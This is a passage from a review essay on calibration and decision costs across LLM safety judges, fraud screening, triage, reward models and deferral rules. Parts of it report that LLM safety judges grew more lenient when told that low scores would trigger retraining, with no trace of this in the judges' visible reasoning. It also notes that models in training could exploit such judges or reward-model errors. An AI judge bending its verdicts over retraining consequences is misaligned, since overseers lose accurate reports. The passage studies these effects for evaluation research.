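The study did not measure how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun, and DeepSeek-R1 ran with a setting that makes its answers vary. Random flips should largely cancel out in an average, so they are a bigger problem for interpreting individual verdicts than for the overall tendency. The experiment also lacks a condition that adds irrelevant text. Weng and colleagues ran such a test by adding version numbers and review notes to their rubric. Across four judges, 35 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe and 8 changed the other way. Irrelevant text can therefore also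 accompany a shift in verdicts, although in their test the shift was towards strictness. The anchoring experiment showed that scores from earlier evaluations can also influence a judge.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for terms such as "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "consequence", and found none. They conclude that reading the reasoning would not reveal the bias. But a keyword search can miss a paraphrase, such as a remark that the evaluation seems important.

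The complete absence of matches is surprising, because the keywords include "production" and "permanently", which one would expect to appear by coincidence in thousands of discussions of harmful replies. The search may have failed, or some of the reasoning may have been missing. Gupta and colleagues refer to 4,560 judgements by DeepSeek-R1 with added text, but their detailed results cover only about 3,460. Searching the same reasoning for a word that must be there, such as "harmful", would show whether the search worked.

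### What a flipped verdict can mean

Both studies record verdicts, which combine a probability with a threshold. Suppose a judge thinks a reply has a 55% chance of being unsafe and calls replies unsafe at 50% or above. The verdict changes to safe if the probability falls to 45% or if the threshold rises to 60%. If only the consequences have changed, lowering the probability would be a mistake, but raising the threshold could be sensible.

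In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the judge's definition of "unsafe" may also have changed, because the prompt didn't include a rubric. In the baseline condition, Qwen labeled 77.2% of refusals to MT-Bench's ordinary questions unsafe. Refusing to answer an ordinary question is rarely dangerous, so the label may have meant something like "unhelpful". Mentioning a safety audit could easily affect how a judge interprets such a vague instruction.

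The possible causes would leave different traces if the judge also reported a probability:

| Cause of the flips | Probability under a fixed rubric | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Stays the same | Only from unsafe to safe, for probabilities between the old and new thresholds |
| Lower probability | Falls | From unsafe to safe, where the probability crosses the threshold |
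| Different definition | Stays the same if the judge follows the rubric | Either direction, if the prompt has no rubric |
| Random variation | Changes as much between identical runs | Both directions |

The most useful extra output would therefore be the probability that the reply breaks a stated rubric, measured with and without the information about consequences and over repeated runs of each prompt. Researchers should also ask for the probability and the verdict in separate calls, since a judge that has already reached a verdict may report a probability that matches it. Gupta and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 5 with each verdict but don't report how it changed. Any change would be hard to interpret anyway, because the prompt didn't explain what the score measured.

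For some models, researchers can read the probability that the next word will be "unsafe". Ding and colleagues use this method, which compares the model's internal scores, z, for the two possible answers:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)].

This is more informative than a bare verdict because it can reveal a shift too small to change the verdict. But it measures how likely the model is to answer "unsafe", which isn't always the probability that the reply is unsafe. Suppose a judge correctly estimates a 20% risk and the prompt tells it to apply a 10:1 penalty. It should answer "unsafe" every time, so this formula should give nearly 100%. Someone who read that figure as a risk estimate would think the penalty had changed the judge's estimate, when the judge had only followed the decision rule.

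Moving the threshold out of the model removes some of this ambiguity. In *CourtGuard* (2026), a judge rates a reply's regulatory threat and practical threat, each from 1 to 3. Software adds the two ratings and returns "safe" for a total of 2 or 3, "borderline" for 4 and "unsafe" for 5 or 6. The cutoffs are fixed, so a verdict can change only if a rating changes. But the ratings are levels of threat, not probabilities, and a judge told the consequences could still raise or lower them.

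Scores can also show whether a change affects all cases alike. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends different remedies depending on how scores change when one judge model replaces another. If all the scores have moved together, a correction is enough. If the ranking of cases has changed, they have to be scored again. If the new judge no longer distinguishes between cases, its scores are useless. The same distinction applies when a prompt adds penalties for errors. A uniform drop of ten points would be easy to correct once measured, but a mix of drops and rises across replies would not.

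### Safety classifiers that report scores

Some newer safety classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a written verdict. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compared several of them on moderation, prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), records of agents' actions and two document-search tasks. One model, Jev, was well calibrated on the moderation dataset WildGuardMix, where the average gap between its scores and the observed frequencies was 3.4 percentage points. On Aegis, another moderation dataset, the gap was 18.3 points, although Jev ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones almost as well as on WildGuardMix.

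Different definitions of "unsafe" in the two datasets could explain part of this gap. Labellers marked 67% of the Aegis test prompts as unsafe, compared with 44% in WildGuardMix. If a model's scores were based on a narrower definition than the Aegis labellers used, they would be too low but would still rank the prompts in roughly the right order. Safety scores that are well calibrated under one rubric can therefore be badly miscalibrated under another.

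Messoudi and Mansar then set risk budgets from 5% to 50%. Under a 15% budget, at most 15% of the prompts the system lets through may be unsafe. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, letting through only prompts with scores below .15 would meet this budget. With Jev on Aegis, 20.8% of the prompts below that cutoff were unsafe. Choosing the cutoff from labelled examples, with a statistical safety margin, reduced this to 11.7%, but it also reduced the share of harmless prompts let through from 83.8% to 67.0%.

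Across all datasets and budgets, the simple cutoff exceeded the budget in 42% of the cases where the researchers could measure the risk, and the more careful method did so in 7.8%. In 129 of 282 cases, the careful method found no cutoff it could guarantee, so the system had to block every input or, in the search tasks, keep every document.

The classifiers did not receive the budget as input. Each one scored an input once, and software outside the model applied the different cutoffs, so changing the budget could not change the score. This is a sound way to use a safety classifier, but it can't show whether scores would change if the prompt included the budget or how serious each kind of error is.

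None of these experiments changed only the penalty for an error and recorded the probability that a reply was unsafe. Ding and colleagues changed what counts as unsafe, and Weng and colleagues changed either the rubric's wording or both its definitions and its default verdict. Gupta and colleagues came closest by changing only the surrounding text, but they didn't define "unsafe", state any penalties for errors or record a probability. A direct test would keep the rubric fixed, vary only the penalties, and compare the reported probabilities with those from repeated runs, as described in "How to test whether a reported probability is invariant".

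## Fraud screening and triage: when decisions change which outcomes are seen

In the code-review experiment, every patch had a test result, whether or not a reviewer approved it, so Kudum and colleagues could check each probability against an outcome. Banks and hospitals often can't do this. A bank that blocks a payment rarely learns whether it was fraudulent, and a hospital that treats a patient may prevent the decline it predicted. A new decision policy can therefore make a model look more or less accurate even if its reported probabilities stay the same.

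### Fraud scores from language models

In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) asked language models to rate the probability of a transaction being fraudulent from 1 to 5. They counted a score of 4 or 5 as fraud. The prompt listed up to ten features of the transaction, such as the amount and the type of card, and 20 similar past transactions labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. It mentioned no costs or threshold, so the decision policy could not directly affect the score.

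The labelled examples made a large difference. Without them, no model had an F1 above .14 on any of the four datasets. One fraudulent purchase of about $12 scored 2 without examples, because the model treated the small amount and common email provider as normal. It scored 4 with examples in which many similar purchases were fraudulent. The score should have changed, because the examples are evidence. With the examples, the best language model reached an F1 of .66 on IEEE-CIS, the most detailed dataset, compared with .82 for TabM, a neural network designed for tables.

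The scores are hard to use as probabilities because the prompt defines only the ends of the scale, with 1 as the lowest probability and 5 as the highest. The table shows the share of transactions scored 4 or 5 that were fraudulent.

| Model, with examples | CCF | ccFraud | IEEE-CIS | PaySim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20% | 59% | 61% | 6% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 68% | 60% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15% | 54% | 54% | 10% |
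| Fraud rate in the whole dataset | 0.17% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0.13% |

With Qwen, a high score meant a 61% risk of fraud on IEEE-CIS and a 6% risk on PaySim. Elkan's bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, so it should refuse a high-scoring payment of that size on IEEE-CIS but approve one on PaySim. A bank would have to measure the fraud rate at each score on its own transactions before it could use its costs to choose a cutoff. Even then, a five-point scale allows only four cutoffs between scores, so many changes in costs would not change its decisions.

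Few studies of language models in fraud work include that kind of measurement. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found that none reported calibration or the dollar cost of a decision. Gabani also says that none gives a clean figure for the time per decision, but one of the 18, by Tan and colleagues, does. With examples in the prompt, their models took about 1 to 20 seconds per transaction on average, not counting the search for the examples. Gabani concludes that the evidence best supports using conventional models for routine decisions and language models for explanations, hard cases and investigations.

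No published experiment appears to have changed only the costs in a fraud-screening prompt and compared the probabilities a language model reported. If none of 18 sources checked calibration, few are likely to have checked this. Banks may have run such tests privately, since Gabani notes that publishing details of a fraud system can help fraudsters. The 20-dataset benchmark doesn't report separate results for phishing or its other subjects.

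### Costs and order value outside the score

Amazon uses a fraud system that keeps the costs of a decision in a separate formula. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe how it combines scores from several risk-assessment modules into one probability of fraud, s. (It is a statistical model, not a language model.) A second step decides whether to pass the order or send it to an investigator. That step uses the order's value v, the profit margin m, the share of the value lost to an undetected fraud d, the cost of an investigation c, and the cost of annoying an honest customer f. The order passes if

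s < (c + f + vm) / (v(m + d) + f).

Suppose an investigation costs $5, an annoyed customer costs $10, the margin is 10% and a fraud loses 90% of the order's value. The formula then gives these limits:

| Order value | An order passes if its fraud probability is below |
|---|---|
| $5 | Any probability passes |
| $50 | 33% |
| $500 | 13% |
| $5,000 | 10% |

An order with a 20% risk passes if it is worth $50 and goes to an investigator if it is worth $500. A $5 order always passes, because investigating it costs more than the shop could lose. The formula assumes that an honest order earns no profit once it goes to an investigator. If honest orders go through after the check, the risk limit for a $500 order falls from 13% to about 3%. The shop can correct that assumption without changing the fraud score.

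Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, studied payments made by AI agents, using data from their own company, Gordon AI. The median payment was $0.007 and one human review cost about $1, or 143 times as much, so reviewing a single payment of that size would lose money even if it were certainly fraudulent. They also tested a language model as a judge of the agents' stated reasoning. It caught 26% of the attacks visible to such a judge and wrongly flagged 13.3% of clean cases, while a simpler pattern-matching judge caught 20% with no false alarms. Srivastava and Paul rightly say that choosing between the two requires a model of the costs.

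FraudFox's scores are less separate from its decision policy than the formula suggests. When the system learns from new orders, it gives more weight to those near the boundary between passing and investigating. Butler and colleagues also train many versions with different weightings and different proportions of fraudulent orders, so that the business can pick one that suits its current number of investigators. If Amazon hires more investigators and switches to another version, the same order may receive a different score.

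A language model that builds fraud detectors could create the same problem. In *SAGE* (2026), a language-model agent designs the detector, and the decision threshold is separate from the fraud probability. But the agent's reward depends on keeping false alarms under a tight limit and catching a minimum share of frauds. A different limit could lead the agent to build a detector that gives the same transaction a different probability. A test that only moved the finished detector's threshold would miss this change.

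### How fraudsters respond

Butler and colleagues give extra weight to orders near the boundary because they expect fraudsters to probe the system and then gather just below that boundary. If they are right, a change in the decision policy can be a good reason to change a probability. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 orders between $450 and $500, of which 10 are fraudulent. It starts to investigate every order above $500, and fraudsters respond by moving 40 of their orders into the lower range. The risk in that range rises from 1% to 4.8%, or 50 of 1,040 orders.

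A model that then raises its estimate for a new $480 order is responding to a higher base rate. It should not raise its estimate for a $480 order from the previous month, because nobody could have placed that order in response to a rule that didn't exist yet. An experimenter can avoid this complication by using past transactions and changing only the costs in the prompt.

The standard correction for a new base rate also becomes less reliable when fraudsters adapt, because those who have learned to place smaller orders no longer look like earlier fraudsters.

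### Missing outcomes after a block

Customers usually complain when someone misuses their card, so the bank eventually learns about most of the frauds it let through. If the bank blocks a payment outright, it usually can't observe whether the payment was fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases receive a label.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 payments a 20% risk of fraud, and 200 of them are fraudulent. Of the 1,000 payments, 500 come from devices the customer has used before, and 40 of these are fraudulent. The other 500 come from new devices, and 160 of these are fraudulent. The bank can see which device each payment came from, but the model isn't given this information. At first, the bank lets every payment through. Later it decides that missed fraud costs more than it had assumed, and blocks the payments from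 new devices.

| Decision policy | Payments let through | Frauds among them | Observed fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Block payments from new devices | 500 | 40 | 8% |

Under the first policy, the model looks perfectly calibrated. Under the second, it seems to overstate the risk by a factor of 2.5, although the scores and payments are the same. Its Brier score still improves from .160 to .088, because the remaining payments are easier to predict. A worse model that gave every payment an 8% risk would look perfectly calibrated under the second policy, even though it would understate the overall risk by more than half.

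If the bank trusted the observed rate, it would mistakenly divide all the scores by 2.5, turning 20% into 8%. If it then dropped the device rule and relied on the adjusted score, it would approve every $100 payment, because 8% is below the 15% threshold in Elkan's example. Those approvals would include payments from new devices, of which 32% are fraudulent. The bank's costs were not an input to the model, but they would have changed the score the bank uses.

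If the bank decided on the score alone, this bias would not arise, because the bank would let through either all the payments with a given score or none of them. The observed fraud rate at each score it let through would still be right, but it would learn nothing about the scores it blocked. Flores and colleagues point out in their clinical paper that a score needs to be accurate only around the thresholds people might use. A bank that lowers its threshold from 50% to 15% stops collecting outcomes across much of that range. To keep collecting them, it could let through a random tenth of the payments it would otherwise block. In the example, it would let through 50 payments from new devices and have to accept about 16 frauds among them. Counting each of these 50 payments ten times would bring the estimated overall rate back to 20%.

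Language models that read past cases can also be affected through the labelled examples in their prompts. The models that Tan and colleagues tested relied heavily on these examples, and Gemma often went by the share of frauds among them. The simulated PaySim data show how strong this influence can be. For 11 of the 13 frauds in the test, all the retrieved examples were fraudulent, and for the other two, none were. With examples, every language model caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85%).

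If a bank recorded every blocked payment as fraud, a stricter blocking policy would add more legitimate payments to its history with the wrong label. The prompt for the next similar payment would then include more examples labelled "fraud", and the model would probably give that payment a higher score. The score could therefore depend on costs even if the prompt didn't mention them. Tan and colleagues used public datasets with fixed labels, so their experiment could not detect this effect.

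### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

In medicine the outcome is usually visible, but the decision can change it. Suppose that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of deteriorating within 24 hours if untreated, and that treatment halves the risk. A hospital that treats only patients whose risk is above 40% will treat none of them and see about 30 deteriorate. If it lowers its threshold to 20%, it will treat all 100 and see about 15 deteriorate. The model reports a 30% risk for each patient in both cases, but after the change its estimates appear to be twice as high as they should be.

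Whether the report should stay at 30% depends on the event:

- "Would deteriorate within 24 hours if untreated" has a probability of 30% under both policies. The hospital's threshold doesn't affect what would happen without treatment.
- "Will deteriorate within 24 hours" has a probability of 30% under the first policy and 15% under the second, because the patient's treatment is part of what determines the outcome.

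The second event is an exception to the rule that the probability shouldn't change with the decision policy. The rule holds for a code patch, since approving a patch doesn't affect whether it fails its tests. It also holds for the first event if its definition is complete. "Deteriorate" might mean dying or needing intensive care, and "untreated" might mean receiving only routine observation. Without such details, one model's probability may be for a patient who will receive antibiotics and another's for a patient who won't.

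The second event is easier to check but dangerous to use for deciding on treatment. If the hospital retrains its model on the treated patients, the model's estimate will fall to 15%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the hospital will stop treating similar patients, and 30% of them will deteriorate. Retraining again will bring the estimate back to 30%, and the hospital will resume treatment. Researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative. Here the estimates could alternate indefinitely even if how ill patients are on arrival never changes.

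The first event has the opposite drawback, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Untreated patients are a fair substitute only if the reason they went untreated is unrelated to their risk. If doctors withheld treatment from patients who looked well, a risk estimate based on the untreated group will be too low.

### Urgency scores that mix risk with capacity

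Hospitals often sort patients by urgency instead of a defined probability. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) describes the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which range from patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to those expected to need no resources. The ESI classifies patients by how ill they are and by the resources they are likely to need. Two patients with the same small risk of deteriorating can therefore get different levels if one needs a scan and blood tests and the other only needs advice. The levels are useful for running a department, but they can't be converted into probabilities of deterioration without more data.

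An undefined "urgency score" from a language model can also depend on how many beds are free. Suppose a model rates a patient's urgency at 80 out of 100 when the ward has ten free beds, and at 50 when it has one. If urgency means priority for a bed, the lower score may be sensible, since the last bed should go to someone who needs it more. But if the hospital reads the score as risk, the patient appears to be at lower risk just because fewer beds are free. Software that also raises its cutoff when beds are scarce would then count the shortage twice. Asking the model for the probability of a defined event and working out priority separately avoids this ambiguity.

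Training on hospital records may make a model's triage levels depend on capacity. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models* notes that staff assign ESI levels inconsistently, especially when workload is high, and cites studies in which only about 30% to 50% of assignments were correct. If nurses tend to choose less urgent levels on crowded nights, a model trained on their records may learn to do the same.

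### Triage experiments with stated costs

The closest medical counterpart to the code-review experiment is in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reused written cases from a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had sent only about 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department. They asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to refer the patient. Some referral prompts stated how many times worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral. The ratios ranged from 0.1, which implies referring patients only when the probability is above about 91%, to 100, which implies a threshold of about 1%.

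Most models changed their referrals in the right direction. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad, GPT-5-mini with reasoning referred about 50% more of the emergencies to hospital without making more unnecessary referrals. The smallest models hardly changed their referrals without reasoning.

As in the earlier study of four diagnostic tasks, Yamin and colleagues then used each model's separately stated probabilities to infer the cost ratio behind its referrals. For GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning, the inferred ratio was close to the ratio in the prompt over most of the range. This is indirect evidence that the beliefs behind their decisions stayed fairly stable, because if the stated costs had shifted those beliefs, the inferred ratios would probably have differed from those in the prompt. The result does not show what the models would have reported if a single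 prompt had asked for both a probability and a decision, as in code review.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 responded less to the cost ratio than the instructions required. As with the diagnostic tasks, they may have applied the wrong threshold, or the stated costs may have changed their probabilities. Yamin and colleagues report only referrals under each ratio, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking for the probability again with the ratio in the prompt would show whether the probabilities changed.

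The event, "needs emergency care", is also open to interpretation. Doctors judged 384 of the original 960 cases to be urgent but were unsure whether the patient should go to an emergency department at once or see a doctor within a day or two. Counting these as emergencies raises the number of emergencies from 64 to 448. A model told that missed emergencies are very harmful might interpret the event more broadly and so raise its probability. A more precisely defined event, such as deterioration within 24 hours, would leave less room for reinterpretation. Written cases do avoid missing or altered outcomes, though, because the standard is the doctors' judgment, not what later happened to a patient.

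Other recent triage benchmarks record either categories or probabilities of a different event. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which covers primary care in Nigeria, every model receives the same prompt and chooses between referring the patient now, referring them today and treating them on site. The benchmark scores these answers under three sets of penalties. One treats a missed emergency as catastrophic, with a penalty of 50, and another represents hospitals near capacity, where an unnecessary urgent referral has a penalty of 8. The prompt leaves out the penalties, so the models can't take them into account. Software can't adjust the answers to the penalties afterwards either, because each answer is only a category. A patient with a 10% risk of an emergency and one with a 45% risk may both get "treat here", although only the first should stay if hospitals are nearly full.

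*ELICITED* (2026) records a probability for each ESI level and compares these with the level in the patient's record. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency than when they were right, so a hospital could use low confidence as a reason to call a doctor. But a 70% probability of "level 2" is a prediction about how staff classified the patient, which depends partly on the resources they expected the patient to need.

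The effect of capacity alone seems to be untested. No published triage experiment appears to have changed only the number of free beds in a prompt and recorded the probability a language model gives that the patient will deteriorate.

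## Reward modelling and deferral: when the score selects the cases

A score that is right on average can be badly wrong for the cases it selects, so it can mislead people who act only on those cases, even if the score itself never changes. Developers often generate several answers to a question and show the user the one with the highest score. Companies use confidence scores to decide which cases go to a person. In both situations, the decision policy determines which scores matter.

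### What a reward model reports

A reward model scores the answers of a language model. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people picked the one they preferred. Many reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))].

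When answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. A single score is not a probability, since adding ten points to both scores leaves the result unchanged. The result is the probability that people like those who labelled the training data would prefer A. This differs from the probability that A is the better answer, because they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

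A trained reward model normally receives only the question and the answer, so its score can't depend on costs or on how many answers are competing. A prompted judge (a general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers) can take these into account, because its instructions may describe how developers will use the grades. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that developers now also use such judges to supply training rewards. In the safety experiments, judges were slightly more lenient on average after reading that low scores would lead to retraining. If a judge that supplies rewards shifted in the same way, the model in training could learn to produce answers that the judge would otherwise have marked down.

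### Choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-N selection means generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is only half its expected score, or about 1.25.

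| Answers to choose from | Expected score of the chosen answer | Expected quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

An answer's score doesn't depend on how many others it competes with, but the winning score overstates quality by more as the number of answers (N) grows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 2.5 points over an average answer implies a 92% chance that people prefer the winner, while a lead of 1.25 points implies only a 78% chance.

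Selection still helps here, since a randomly chosen answer has an expected quality of 0. Halving every score would remove the overstatement for any N, because expected quality is half the score at every level. In practice, the highest scores may need a different correction from the rest, and most checks of a reward model average over all its scores, which can hide the difference.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when this matters. If N is 64, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores, so the result depends on how good those few answers really are. Assuming that quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of it, they prove that the shape of the errors decides what happens as N grows:

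- With normal errors, the expected quality keeps rising towards the best possible.
- With Laplace errors, which include more large mistakes, it levels off.
- With still heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the quality of a random answer.

Suppose quality can't exceed 1 and an answer scores 10. Either a bad answer with quality 0 had an error of 10, or an excellent one with quality 1 had an error of 9. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 9 is far more likely than one of 10, so the answer is probably excellent. If they have very heavy tails, the two errors are almost equally likely, and the score is little help in telling which answer it is. Gui and colleagues also show that, even with normal errors, selecting by score can do worse than chance if bad answers have the noisiest scores.

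They then examined 13 real reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the answers with scores in the top eighth were worse than average, and all six involved a set of programming problems. With one reward model, InternLM2-7B, the top-scoring program out of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random one. But the failures were rare, and a simple measure of how well each model ranked right answers above wrong ones predicted them almost as well as a check of the top scores. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) also defend best-of-N. They prove that with a well-chosen N it can be the best available way to produce answers that beat a competitor's, although it can still exploit errors in the reward model.

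Selection can also distort a model's stated confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers a user who requires a minimum confidence and a reward model that never penalises an answer for stating a higher one. For example, a model might have a true success rate of 60% but report anywhere from 50% to 90% on different attempts, while the user requires 70%. As the developer generates more attempts, the selected answer is more likely to be one that reports close to 90%. The selected reports therefore move further from the true rate, even if the reward model adds no random error.

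### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

Developers often check an LLM judge by correlating its scores with trusted labels across many questions. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how this check can mislead them. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset supplied reference scores.

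The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was .47 overall but only .27 among answers to the same prompt. Suppose all four answers to an arithmetic question are good and all four answers to an obscure legal question are poor. If a judge gives every arithmetic answer 90 and every legal answer 40, its scores will correlate well with the reference scores but won't help anyone choose among the four answers to either question. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts.

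GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers were tied. Its choices captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice, a measure Landesberg calls recovery. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, versus about 25% for a random pick.

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
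|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .87 | .70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .59 | .42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .56 | .47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | .47 | .27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .31 | .23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the correlation within a prompt for all five. The same is true in the best-of-16 example, where the correlation between score and quality is .71 and selection achieves 1.25 of a possible 1.77, or 71%.

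Some of the lost improvement may not be real. Two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions, and the reference scores are imperfect, so the "best" answer may sometimes be best only by chance. But GPT-5.2 recovered 69%, which suggests that imperfect labels can't explain most of the weaker judges' shortfall.

Recalibrating the scores with corrections that preserved their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but changed recovery by only −0.3 percentage points. This is expected, because such a correction can make scores more accurate without changing which answer scores highest.

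Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers worked better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed amount of computing. Landesberg also asked the judge for the probability that answer A was better than answer B, the same kind of number a Bradley–Terry model produces. These stated probabilities had an average calibration error of .12, compared with .27 for probabilities calculated from the model's next-word scores.

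The experiment covers a single round of selection with a fixed judge. Landesberg did not train a model on the scores, so his results can't show how the errors would grow if a model learned to exploit them.

### The break-even rule for deferral

Deferral uses a score to select cases for a person to decide. Let p be the probability that the automatic decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong decision and c_h the cost of handing the case over. If the person always decides correctly, handing over is cheaper when

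(1 − p) × c_w > c_h,

which means

p < 1 − c_h / c_w.

If a mistake is five times as bad as a handover, the system should act alone only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

People make mistakes too. The more general rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. With the same costs, two cases might look like this:

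| | Model is right | Person is right | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 75% | 99% | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Case B | 60% | 65% | 2.00 | 2.75 |

The company should hand over case A and let the model decide case B, even though the model is less likely to be right about B. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) allow for reviewers' errors in this way in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*. They tested conventional classifiers on 15 datasets and derived the review cost above which handing cases over no longer saves money.

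The penalty for a handover can change from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts who are sometimes busy. If a long queue raises the penalty from 1 to 2, the threshold in the simple rule falls from 80% to 60%, but the model's chance of being right stays the same. The proposed system learns from later feedback how reliable each confidence level is, so it doesn't need calibrated confidence. That feedback would be much harder to use if the meaning of 70% confidence changed with the length of the queue.

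Several systems keep these costs outside the model. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes content moderation software that compares a confidence score with a threshold based on the costs of errors and human review. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the classifier Jev grades answers and passes a case to GPT-6 if its confidence is below .90. Jev passed 23% of the cases to GPT-6, and together they matched GPT-6's accuracy (90.2% against 90.0%) for a third of the price. The paper notes that the costs of errors, if known, would determine the threshold.

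A second model improves accuracy only if it is right where the first one is wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, classifiers such as Jev tended to make the same mistakes as the language models they deferred to. Combining the two gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds.

### A deferral threshold for IT tickets

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, applied the break-even rule to a public dataset of 47,837 IT help desk tickets from employees, sorted into eight categories. The penalty is 0 for a correct automatic routing, 1 for sending the ticket to a person, and 5 for a wrong routing. Gupta chose these penalties for illustration, and they give the same 80% threshold as above.

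He compared four classifiers trained on labelled tickets with four language models. Each language model worked once without examples and once with three examples per category, for eight conditions in all. For the trained classifiers, he chose the threshold that gave the lowest cost on a separate calibration set, then measured the cost on new tickets:

| Trained classifier | Fitted threshold | Cost per ticket, routing everything | Cost per ticket, with the threshold | Reduction |
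|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .60 | .763 | .472 | 38.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | .70 | .687 | .434 | 36.7% |
| Random forest | .60 | .910 | .571 | 37.3% |
| DistilBERT | .90 | .615 | .396 | 35.5% |

The fitted thresholds differ from 80% because the scores aren't perfectly calibrated. Gupta's figures imply that logistic regression was right on about 84% of tickets with scores between .60 and .70, and on about 73% of those between .50 and .60. Its accuracy therefore passed 80% at a score of roughly .60. Applying the theoretical threshold of .80 to the scores would have raised the cost from .472 to .556, because people would have handled many tickets that the classifier could route well.

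For the language models, Gupta converted each stated confidence into a probability, based on how often the model had been right at that confidence level on 500 labelled tickets. He then applied the fixed 80% rule. In seven of the eight conditions, no ticket reached the threshold, so the rule deferred all 1,000 test tickets at a cost of 1 each. In the remaining condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples routed 19 tickets, all correctly, which lowered the average cost to 0.981.

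Deferring every ticket was sensible because the predictions were so weak. The best language model chose the right category for 47.7% of the tickets, so routing all of them would have cost about 2.6 per ticket. GPT-4o-mini with examples stated 100% confidence for every ticket but was right only 45.9% of the time. The correction changed each of these reports to 48%, which was close to the model's true accuracy, but because every ticket had the same value, it still couldn't be used to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

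The comparison doesn't show that language models are unsuited to this work. The classifiers were trained on 33,486 labelled tickets, whereas the language models were given the category names and at most 24 examples, with no definitions of vague categories such as "Miscellaneous". The language models were also small or inexpensive.

The study also cannot show whether costs affect a reported probability, because the prompt asked for a category and a confidence without mentioning costs. Gupta did try 16 combinations of costs on the logistic regression scores, but the scores stayed the same and only the policy changed.

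### Telling the model what a handover costs

No published deferral experiment appears to have changed only the cost of handing a case to a person and compared the probabilities a model stated. Some have told models the cost but recorded only their choices. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Most prompts included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases. Each model made a prediction and then decided whether to act on it or hand the case over.

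Some prompts added that a wrong answer costs four times as much as a handover, which implies a threshold of 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that matched this threshold:

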